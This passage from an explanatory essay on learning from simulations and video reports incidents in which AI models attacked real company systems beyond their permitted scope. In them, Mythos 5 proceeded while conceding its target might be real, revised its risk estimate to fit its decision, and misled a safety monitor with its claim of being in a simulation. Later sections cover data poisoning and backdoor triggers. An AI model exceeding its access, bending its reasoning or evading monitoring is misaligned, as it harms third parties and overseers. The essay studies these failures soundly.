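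The new interpretation is based largely on replays, in which the researchers went back to a chosen point in a recorded run, changed the model's input, and let it continue many times. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of these results as signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the result as such a sign after only 1% of its actions.

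Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence. The copies had the same training, so this also counts against the idea that training simply made it assume everything is simulated. They lacked the misleading prompt and the long history of an attack already under way.

In another experiment, the researchers added signs that the target was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. This raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. In one replay, it reasoned that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless". An explicit notice that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated one.

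In one exchange, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. By the inequality above, that is far too high to justify an attack that would do much more harm than good. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. The model seems to have based its estimate on its decision to continue.

The internal research model fits the three-premise argument better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it had reached a sealed replica, a conclusion it repeated in 75% of replays. Its behaviour also depended on this conclusion. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning at a later point, the model always backed off if the statement said the situation was real and never did if it said the situation was simulated. Its decision to stop, which had looked encouraging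 in July, may have been lucky, because when it was replayed without such a statement from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Opus 4.7 did not take the real world for a simulation. When questioned during the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. More evidence that the setting was real only lowered the share of replays in which the model acted against the company's system from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages or data, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. The early version of Opus 4.6 also never described its surroundings as simulated, and generally treated its targets as part of the exercise.

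Only one of the four incidents is a fairly clear case of a false belief about reality. In the Mythos 5 incident, the belief may have been more of an excuse than a cause, and the two Opus incidents arose from a false belief about permission.

A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation can mislead an observer even if the belief didn't drive the model's actions. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

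The developer did this analysis itself, and the replays imitate the original environments imperfectly. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate from this investigation and relied solely on an internal Anthropic report from August. METR's November report on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is also separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The eventual findings could be more independent than the review, over which Anthropic had a veto, because METR can now publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions (CNA, *Anthropic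 grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*).

### Traces of the belief in training

Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of the behaviour. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks on mock websites and applications, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning correctly that it was in a sandbox.

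Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulations. This is the first premise of the three-premise argument, but the evidence for it is weak. The excuse became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, which we would not expect if the reward had reinforced it, and Anthropic found no single root cause. However, a model might learn that its surroundings are usually simulated without being rewarded for writing that down.

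There is better evidence that training can reduce the bias. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained a second branch with more environments that teach respect for boundaries. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only if it accepts failure. This branch averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such environments out of the final model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, but it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

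### Behaviour in simulated and real settings

Several other findings bear on whether an agent's conduct depends on believing the consequences are real. Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described some part of its surroundings as fake. Mythos 5 usually described the whole environment that way, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted the infrastructure as real and took the people for bots or actors.

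This striking pattern doesn't establish that the belief caused the harm, particularly for a model that also went ahead in replays where it admitted that its target might be real. The automated auditor running the scenario was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, and the models were right that the setting was a simulation.

In Anthropic's June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, by contrast, models misbehaved more when they said the situation was real. Both results fit the premise that belief affects conduct, but together they contradict the simpler idea that an agent is always bolder when it believes it is in a simulation. The effect probably depends on what the agent thinks the simulation is for. A model that suspects its ethics are being tested has a reason to behave well, while a model ordered to attack a mock company may feel permitted to do so if it suspects the company isn't real.

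In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead for Cursor's coding agent Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake and behaves differently in training than in production. In a fake environment, it may try tricks that it has learned will earn more reward there. Cursor takes the problem seriously enough to make its training environments resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, but Cassano gives no figures on how common the problem is.

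### Realistic or recognisable simulations

An agent that can recognise a simulator can learn to act one way inside it and another way everywhere else. Training then mainly shapes how the agent acts in the simulator, and a good test result is weak evidence of how it will act for a customer.

If the simulator is perfect, the agent's observations are the same in simulation and in the real world. Its policy π(a | o) depends only on those observations, so it must act the same way in both. Test results then carry over to real use, but so does every bad habit that the simulator did not penalize. Realistic simulators also teach an agent that a convincing website or a valid security certificate is not evidence that it is in the real world, so it is less likely to hesitate when it encounters a real one.

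Telling an agent in the prompt whether its surroundings are real doesn't fully solve this problem. An agent that learns to rely on such a statement can be misled when the statement is false, as it was in the July incidents.

The dilemma is much less severe if careless behaviour is penalised in the simulator too. If the penalty for ramming a door matches how much a broken door would matter to the owner, a robot that can't tell the two hallways apart will be careful in both. Anthropic's boundary training applies a similar idea to language models. But as with any reward, the designer has to anticipate the damage.

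Security tests are harder to fix in this way, because their purpose is to find out what a model can do when it attacks. It may help if the agent acts according to which systems it is allowed to access, whether or not they are real. Opus 4.7 responded far more to a ban on access than to evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic has acknowledged that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic also believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the intrusions, but an agent that does real work usually needs access to real systems.

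A statement of scope also has to stay effective over runs that can last more than a thousand actions. In replays, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

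## What recorded video leaves out

A video of somebody carrying a cup shows real behaviour and real physics, so it avoids many of a simulator's errors. But it doesn't show what the camera couldn't see, such as how hard the person gripped the cup or why they slowed down at the kitchen door. It also doesn't record the actions that behaviour cloning needs. And because it shows only one course of events, it can't show whether the person would have dropped the cup if they had walked faster.

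### Labelling actions after the fact

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, showed at OpenAI how to fill in missing actions on a large scale. They used the video game Minecraft and worked in four steps:

1. Contractors played the game while a program recorded the screen, their key presses and their mouse movements. This produced 1,962 hours of video with known actions.
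2. The team trained an inverse dynamics model on these hours.
3. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web, kept about 70,000 hours without distractions such as overlaid logos, and had the inverse dynamics model label them.
4. They trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning, treating the inferred actions as true.

The labeller and the policy differ in what they can see:

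labeller: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)  policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The labeller can use later frames of the recording, so if a door opens in the next frame, it can infer that the player has just pressed the key that opens it. The policy has to choose the key before the door opens, which means predicting what a player would want to do. Labelling is therefore easier, and the labeller needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a policy cloned from the same recordings.

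The cloned policy learned to fell trees and make planks, but it built only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training on videos of the early game and then reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Reinforcement learning without the videos earned almost no reward.

Later systems apply the same method to ordinary computer work. Standard Intelligence trained FDM-1 on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings. Its labeller first fills in the actions it predicts with the most confidence, then uses them to work out the ambiguous ones. For example, a copy command may become apparent only when the person later pastes the text.

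In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million steps. One model detected when each action happened and what type it was, and another inferred details such as where the person clicked. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these steps and then on demonstrations with known actions. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, it completed 14.1% of tasks when limited to 20 steps and 15.8% when limited to 50. A model trained only on the demonstrations completed 9.3% with either limit.

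### Wrong labels

VPT's labeller identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in contractors' recordings. Baker and colleagues couldn't check its accuracy on the web videos, because nobody knows which keys those players pressed. When they trained labellers on different amounts of data, the cloned policies crafted nothing unless the labeller had at least 10 hours of data, and improved little once it had more than 100 hours.

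Desktop recordings are harder to label. The table shows how VideoAgentTrek's labeller performed. The first column of results comes from recordings with known actions, and the second from 500 actions that the labeller inferred from web tutorials and people checked by hand.

| Action | Found by the detector | Details judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 76% | 71.3% |
| Scroll | 80% | 73.5% |
| Typing | 64% | 67.1% |
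| Drag | 52% | 36.6% |
| Key press | 8% | 36.2% |
| All | 70% | 65.8% |

Together, these rates suggest that the system correctly recovers fewer than half of all actions. The agent still improved, so noisy labels can be useful, but an average improvement doesn't show which habits the agent failed to learn. If the labeller's mistakes depend only on the true action, a cloned policy approaches

π(a | o) = Σ p(a′ | o) · q(a | a′), summed over all true actions a′

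where p(a′ | o) is how often people take action a′ in situation o, and q(a | a′) is how often the labeller records it as a. Suppose people save their work with a keyboard shortcut in 10% of situations of a certain kind. If the labeller detects only 8% of key presses, the shortcut appears in just 0.8% of the labels, and the agent learns to save less than a tenth as often as people do.

More video from the same labeller would not correct this. Errors scattered over many actions do less harm, because the true action can remain the most common label. The risk is greatest for actions that protect the user but barely change the screen, such as saving, although Lu and colleagues did not test saving specifically.

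Standard Intelligence compared FDM-1 models trained on inferred actions with models trained on recorded ones. The models trained on inferred actions did better on mouse tasks but learned typing more slowly, which the company believes is due to labelling errors.

A few bad recordings in a small dataset can make a robot fail much more often. In *Imitating What Works*, Zhai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 videos of people for each of four tasks and tracked how the objects moved. They tested each movement on a simulated robot and discarded those that failed with every grasp, mostly because of tracking errors. For picking up and placing a bottle, discarding 6 of the 50 movements raised the real robot's successes from 6 to 16 out of 20 attempts. Filtering helped less with stirring and pouring and made no difference to drawing.

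The reasons behind an action are even harder to recover. For each step, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write a short thought stating what the person intended and what they expected to happen. GPT-5 received the screen before and after the action, along with anything the presenter said within a minute before or after it, so these thoughts can contain hindsight. An agent that learns from them may become overconfident in predicting the results of its actions, though this is conjecture.

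### The driver and the brake light

Even with perfect action labels, a policy can respond to the wrong part of the scene. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking.

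Suppose the video has 20 frames per second and the driver brakes for one second in every ten. In each frame, the driver's previous action determines whether the brake light is on. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes two mistakes in every 200 frames, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops, so it predicts 99% of the driver's actions correctly. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the policy has braked.

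This is *causal confusion*, where a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical sign as low error on recorded data but poor performance once the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. A test on more recordings from the same drivers would miss the fault, because a human still decides when to brake in those recordings.

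Covering the dashboard light may not be enough. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that can infer the previous action from several past frames. If the car has just slowed down, the driver was probably braking and will probably continue. The policy can score well by repeating the previous action. Memory helps a robot adapt to an unfamiliar floor, but it also gives a cloned policy more opportunities to learn this shortcut.

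A policy trained on video can also miss information that the demonstrator had. A person carrying a cup may slow down because they hear a child in the next room, but a silent video shows only the slower walk. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that cloning a demonstrator's behavior doesn't guarantee matching their performance when hidden factors influence the demonstrations. In the experiments in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the success rate of every ordinary imitation method fell to nearly 0% when the hidden factors changed between training and use. Methods that adjusted for the causal structure generally kept much more of their performance, but one of them also failed completely in the mazes with a simulated humanoid.

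De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies that rely on different sets of cues and then intervene to find out which cues matter. Such tests could be dangerous with real cars. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting situation instead, which requires control over how the recordings begin. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator was looking, which ordinary web video rarely includes.

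These studies show that causal confusion occurs, but not how common it is in agents trained on web video. De Haan and colleagues saw signs of it in natural imitation tasks, but tested their remedy only in simpler, artificial ones. Pfrommer and colleagues used two simple control problems.

### Human hands and robot grippers

A computer agent can at least use the same keys as the person in the recording, but a robot has to translate a human movement into one that its own body can make. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) separated the difficulty of finding out where the hand moved from the difficulty of adapting that movement to a robot.

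The researchers used 532 cooking videos filmed from the cook's head and from four or five other angles. Combining the views gave accurate hand positions. For comparison, they also estimated the positions from the head camera alone, which is closer to what a developer can do with internet video. The table shows average success on six real robot tasks, with 150 robot demonstrations per task in every case.

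| Training data and method | Success |
|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 12.0% |
| With human video, single-camera hand positions | 24.7% |
| With human video, accurate hand positions | 41.5% |
| As above, but one set of action layers for humans and robots | 17.5% |

Single-camera estimates placed the joints of the hand an average of 186 mm from their true positions. Correcting for the hand's overall position, orientation and size reduced the error to 16 mm. The estimated hand therefore had about the right shape but was often in the wrong place.

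The results varied widely between tasks, and the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of label overlap. A second test gives more direct evidence that accuracy matters. When the researchers added random errors of realistic size to the accurate positions, success on two tasks fell from 48.3% to 20.0%.

The last row of the table shows that accurate labels aren't enough. Most of the benefit disappeared when the network used the same layers to process human and robot actions, because people's natural movements differ too much from the robot's. The benefit of human video also shrank as robot data increased. With 500 robot demonstrations per task, the success rate was 66.1% with human video and 53.6% without.

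A robot with a two-finger gripper can't copy most human grasps. Zhai and colleagues therefore copy only the object's movement and choose the grasp separately. A firm grasp can still be wrong for the task, as when somebody holds a door handle from below and can't turn it. In tests with a bottle, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts when it picked randomly among firm grasps, and in 16 of 20 when it chose grasps suited to the movement.

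Their simulator assumes that the object sticks to the gripper, so it cannot rule out grasps that would let a real bottle slip. The videos don't help much either, because a camera doesn't measure grip force. The missing force data probably makes robots trained on video worse at handling fragile objects, but neither study measured that effect.

### Polished successes and missing recoveries

People choose what to record and what to publish. Suppose half of all cup deliveries are careful and half are hasty, and that, as before, careful ones succeed 90% of the time and hasty ones 50%. If people publish only the successes, hasty deliveries make up 36% of the videos instead of 50%. A robot cloned from those videos is therefore somewhat more careful on average than one cloned from all deliveries. But every hasty delivery in the videos succeeds, and no video shows what to do when a cup starts to slip.

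A preference for spectacular videos has the opposite effect. If people publish every successful hasty delivery but only 30% of the careful ones, about 65% of the videos show hasty delivery. A robot that copies these videos will hurry more often than people do and will break more cups.

The absence of failures in training data has measurable effects on robots. *EgoRecovery* (2026) tested whether a robot could complete its task starting from a failed position. The table gives the average success rate for each type of training data. Every policy also trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations.

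| Additional training data | Success after a failure |
|---|---|
| 300 successful human demonstrations | 0.0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries | 71.2% |

Human video contained useful information about recovery, but it helped much more once the robot also had examples from its own body. A network designed to make better use of the human recoveries raised the last figure to 85.0%. *RESample* (2025) reports a smaller benefit on ordinary tasks, where adding recoveries from the policy's typical failures improved success by up to 12 percentage points with at most 20% more training data.

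World models trained mostly on successes predict success too often. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a model trained on the standard LIBERO data predicted something resembling success for 80% of 484 action sequences that failed. Four models that were also trained on failures did so for 30 to 43%. On a real robot arm, adding failures to the training data cut the rate from 90% to 33%. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that pretrained world models predicted the outcome of failed grasps barely better than a picture in which nothing moved. A policy trained inside such a model could learn to rely on grasps that fail in reality.

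*World Models Dream of Success* also shows why it is a problem to show a model only one course of events per situation. The paper changed the actions in successful demonstrations and checked which versions then failed. After training on these failures, the gap between the values the model assigned to success and failure was 0.124. After training on the same number of failures from a policy's own attempts, it was only 0.014. Seeing different actions in the same situation seems to teach a model much more about their consequences than seeing unrelated failures does.

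All these figures come from robot experiments. Public video plausibly favours spectacle and hides near misses, but none of these studies measured how strongly. Long tutorials may include some useful recoveries from mistakes. Lu and colleagues credit their videos with teaching the agent to persist after mistakes, because only the model trained on video benefited from the higher step limit. However, the improvement amounts to roughly six of the benchmark's tasks, and longer tutorials could have helped in other ways.

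### Poisoning public video

Anyone can publish a video, including someone who wants to influence the agents that learn from it. *Poisoning* means adding data to the training stream to change what a model learns. A poisoned tutorial might demonstrate a harmful habit or plant a backdoor that only a rare cue triggers.

An attacker may not need much money or data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for about $60. The datasets were lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired, so an attacker could buy those domains and replace the images.

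In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This worked in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger dataset will weaken the effect of poisoned documents.

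Both experiments involved images or text, and producing gibberish is much simpler than carrying out a harmful sequence of actions. The closest evidence for recorded behaviour is the limited attack on world models by Rathbun and colleagues. In a system like VideoAgentTrek, the labeller might also miss the poisoned action, and later training on trusted demonstrations might weaken its effect.

Lu and colleagues accept a whole YouTube channel if at least 80% of a sample of its videos meet their standards. Software then keeps the segments in which a mouse cursor is visible most of the time. These checks find clear recordings of computer use, but the recordings can still teach harmful habits. That leaves an opening for attackers to poison the videos, and they can also submit misleading ratings once an agent is in service.

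### What careful movements reveal about danger

Recordings of people can also make a robot safer. A person carrying a full cup usually takes a wide path around a laptop, which tells an observer something about the danger without anyone having to spill the coffee. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, use such distances to build maps of risk. For a pair of objects φ at distance d, they calculate

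v(d, φ) = P(distance < d | safe, φ) · P(safe | φ)

A low v means high risk. The first factor comes from videos of safe behaviour and measures how often people bring the two objects closer together than d. If people almost never move a cup within 30 cm of a laptop, this factor is close to zero when d is 30 cm. The second factor is a general estimate of how safe the pair is, based on ChatGPT's ratings of about 60,000 pairs of objects.

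In 16 robot experiments, 14 people rated how risky the movements looked. Movements planned with the risk map were rated best in 134 of 224 cases, and those of a person steering the robot were rated best in 62. Two policies that had learned directly from about 30 careful demonstrations were rated best in 13 and 14 cases. Careful behaviour of this kind was therefore more useful for estimating risk than for training a policy to copy it.

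However, the videos were seven short clips that one participant recorded after being asked to move objects safely, not footage from the internet. Much of the knowledge about unfamiliar objects came from the language model. The ratings also measure how safe the movements looked, not how often accidents happened.

By Bayes' rule, the formula should also divide by how often the two objects come that close in general, safely or not. Estimating this would require unsafe examples. The team leaves the term out by assuming that, apart from safety and the demands of a task, distances don't depend on which objects are involved. But task demands do affect distances in real kitchen videos, where cooks hold knives close to their fingers to chop, so a risk map trained on these videos could underestimate the danger of a knife near a hand.

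## How small imitation errors accumulate

Recordings of polished work rarely show how to recover from mistakes, yet a cloned policy needs to recover more often than the people it copies. Suppose the cup robot steers two centimetres too far left on its way through a doorway. No demonstrator did that, so the robot's view of the door frame is now slightly different from anything in its recordings, and its next decision is a little less reliable. If that decision is also wrong, the robot moves even further from what it has seen, so the policy's own errors cause distribution shift.

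Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem. A program that mislabels one photograph receives the same next photograph as it would have otherwise.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the time

Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how badly small imitation errors can accumulate, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) built on the result. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, and give each step a penalty between 0 (no problem) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the clone's error rate, meaning how often, averaged over all steps, it would choose a different action from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator reached. A test on held-out recordings measures this rate.

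The derivation follows a run up to the first slip. Until then the clone has done what the demonstrator would have done, so the chance that the first slip comes at step t is at most eₜ, the error rate at that step. After the slip, the recordings no longer tell us anything about the clone's behaviour, so the bound assumes a cost of 1 for every remaining step:

extra cost ≤ Σₜ eₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ eₜ = T²e

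One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can ruin. If the error rate e is the same at every step, the first sum is about T²e/2. Error does grow quadratically in some tasks, so no general bound can rule it out.

The result is better for a learner that has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself. Let e now stand for that rate, and let u be the most that one slip can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine handing the last step of the run to the demonstrator, then the last two, and so on until the demonstrator does everything. Each handover changes a single step, where the learner disagrees with the demonstrator with probability eₜ and the disagreement costs at most u. Adding up all T handovers gives

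extra cost ≤ uTe

If a demonstrator can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If no one can correct it, as with a smashed cup, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²e.

### One minute and ten minutes

A robot that makes 30 decisions a second makes 1,800 in a minute. If each decision has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in that minute is 1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 16%. The table compares two tasks at this error rate. In the recoverable task, each error takes the robot off course for one second, or 30 decisions. In the unrecoverable task, the robot drops the cup at the first error, which wastes all later decisions.

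| Length of run | Decisions | Chance of a slip | Average loss, recoverable | Average loss, unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,800 | 16% | about 5 decisions | about 153 decisions |
| 10 minutes | 18,000 | 83% | about 54 decisions | about 9,650 decisions |

A run ten times as long has 10 times the loss in the recoverable task and about 63 times the loss in the unrecoverable one. The second figure isn't closer to 100 because many slips in the longer runs come after the cup has already fallen, which would happen less if slips were rarer. Real slips also cluster at difficult moments, so the table illustrates how loss grows but doesn't predict the loss for any particular robot.

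An agent trained by imitation may be unable to recover from mistakes that a person could correct, as happened with the EgoRecovery robots that were trained only on successful attempts.

### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
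2. The policy runs, and a program records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can make some of the decisions in the early rounds so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

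The team tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A kart trained by plain cloning kept falling off, and more demonstrations didn't help because nearly all the expert's laps looked alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, each about one lap long, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a good distance, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. With DAgger, the player reached those states during training, the expert labeled them, and the player learned to get free.

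The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program used its guess for one letter to help identify the next, but each guess was only a small part of the next input, so a mistake changed that input very little.

DAgger also guarantees that one of its policies has an extra cost of at most uTe plus a constant, where e is the error rate of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states collected. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. For the one-minute recoverable task above, that would be tens of thousands if we ignore constants, although the kart needed only 15. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. The error rate e can stay high if the learner cannot represent what the expert does. Mario's expert, for instance, was a planning program with full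 access to the game's internal state.

DAgger poses a safety risk because a partly trained policy has to act. The policy learns to recover from mistakes by making them, and the expert's labels arrive too late to prevent any damage. The racing game put the kart back on the track after it fell off, but a delivery robot would have to hit real tables to learn what to do after hitting one.

### When a person takes the controls

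In *human-gated DAgger*, a person watches the learner and takes over when it is going wrong, and the recorded correction becomes training data. Taking over is also easier for the expert, since few people can say what steering angle they would have chosen while somebody else was driving. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence uses this method, with an expert who monitors some of the robot's attempts and can take over by remote control.

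A takeover limits the damage only if the person reacts in time. At the rate above, the policy makes another 30 decisions if the person takes one second to react. The timing of the takeover also determines what the policy can learn. Always stepping in early keeps the robot safer, but the recordings then don't show how to recover from serious trouble, which the robot will need to do once nobody is watching. Blocking a dangerous action also prevents harm, but unlike a takeover, it doesn't show the robot what to do instead.

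### When plain cloning is enough

The T²e bound multiplies the number of steps a slip can ruin, which is at most T, by the chance of a slip somewhere in the run, which is at most Te. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that this chance doesn't always grow with T. They analyse the usual form of cloning, which maximises log-probability, and measure error over whole runs instead of single steps.

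Their argument relies on a symmetry. The clone and the demonstrator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement during a run is the same whichever of them is in control. A developer can therefore bound the clone's performance in use from the demonstrator's recordings, without an extra penalty for the change of states. With n recorded runs, the result is

extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ

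Here R is the largest possible total reward for a run, and |Π| is the number of policies that the network could represent. T doesn't appear in the bound, so longer runs don't weaken the guarantee if the task gives a single reward at the end. If the task gives up to 1 per step, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. The T²e bound still holds, but longer demonstrations contain more examples, which can lower e.

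The result depends on several conditions. The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. A network trained on silent video cannot do this if the demonstrator was responding to a sound. The demonstrator must also act the same way every time in the same state. If the demonstrator's actions vary, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T² when every step carries a reward. Finally, the network must use the same weights at every step of the run, as nearly all current networks do.

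Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of consulting the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on the linear growth in general. They still expect such methods to help in practice, for example when the network cannot fully represent the expert. In their experiments with an Atari game and a simulated walking task, the clone's shortfall, adjusted for run length, did not grow as the runs got longer, which fits the theory.

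### When every action is slightly wrong

A computer agent can press exactly the key that the demonstrator pressed, but a robot's steering angles and grip forces are continuous. A policy that outputs 3.21 where the demonstrator used 3.22 has made an error by the definition above. Its error rate is therefore practically 1 however well it has learned, which makes both bounds useless. The robot's performance depends instead on whether these small deviations shrink or grow.

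Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that they can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die away if left alone. They construct tasks in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings has an error in use of at least

constant × 1.05ᵀ × (error on the demonstrator's states)

up to a ceiling. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help.

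This happens because the demonstrations lack information the clone needs. Suppose every demonstrator drives exactly down the middle of a corridor. The recordings could then come from either of two robots that respond differently to steering after a sideways drift. The clone has to react to drift somehow, but any smooth reaction consistent with the recordings will amplify the drift in at least one of the robots. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both but would fail to deliver the cups.

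A deviation that grows by 5% with each decision is about 131 times as large after 100 decisions and about 17,300 times as large after 200. At 30 decisions a second, a deviation of a hundredth of a millimetre would reach 17 centimetres in under seven seconds. The 5% comes from the constructed tasks, and nobody has measured it on a real robot. If a system is unstable without the demonstrator's corrections, like a pole balanced on a hand, the error can double with each decision. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in the worst case no method that learns only from recordings can prevent this.

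In one simulation, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell throughout training, while its deviation in use rose. A developer who selected the version with the lowest held-out error would have chosen one of the worst in use.

The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. Foster and colleagues limit how often a clone departs from the demonstrator at all, which makes sense when it can match most runs exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues measure how far a clone drifts when it can't match any run exactly. Rounding a robot's actions to a fixed list doesn't safely make the first analysis apply, because the rounding errors can themselves grow exponentially. But the exponential result concerns the worst case, and the walking task in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions. An agent that types is therefore closer to the conditions of Foster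 and colleagues' more favourable theory, while a robot's outlook depends on its mechanics and its data.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path and the demonstrator's own corrections keep the system stable. An agent may therefore learn more from someone who drives a little unevenly and keeps correcting than from someone who drives perfectly.

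### Predicting actions in chunks

Most recent robot policies use *action chunking*: they predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several before observing again. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, policies that used chunks of four or eight actions avoided the exponential growth in error. They attribute this to the policy being unable to react badly to its own small errors during a chunk, so in a stable system those errors fade. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise argues that chunking is enough to prevent exponential growth in systems that are stable without feedback.

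Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on whether this is the full explanation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to the use of older observations, and less to making fewer separate decisions. The later actions in a chunk depend on a view from before the robot had drifted as far, and that view looks more like the training data.

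Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the assumption that small errors fade by themselves. He added a small error to the robot's action in many states across twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether it grew, first while the robot finished its chunk of planned actions without new observations and then while it replanned. The error clearly shrank in only a small share of states. Among the states that gave a clear result, it often grew, and replanning seldom made it shrink instead. The study is by a single independent researcher and leaves some states unclassified, but it weakens any safety argument that relies on errors fading by themselves.

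Chunking also creates a direct safety risk, because the robot doesn't respond to new camera images until the chunk ends. At 30 actions a second, a robot executing a chunk of 30 could take up to a second to react to a toddler stepping in front of it.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

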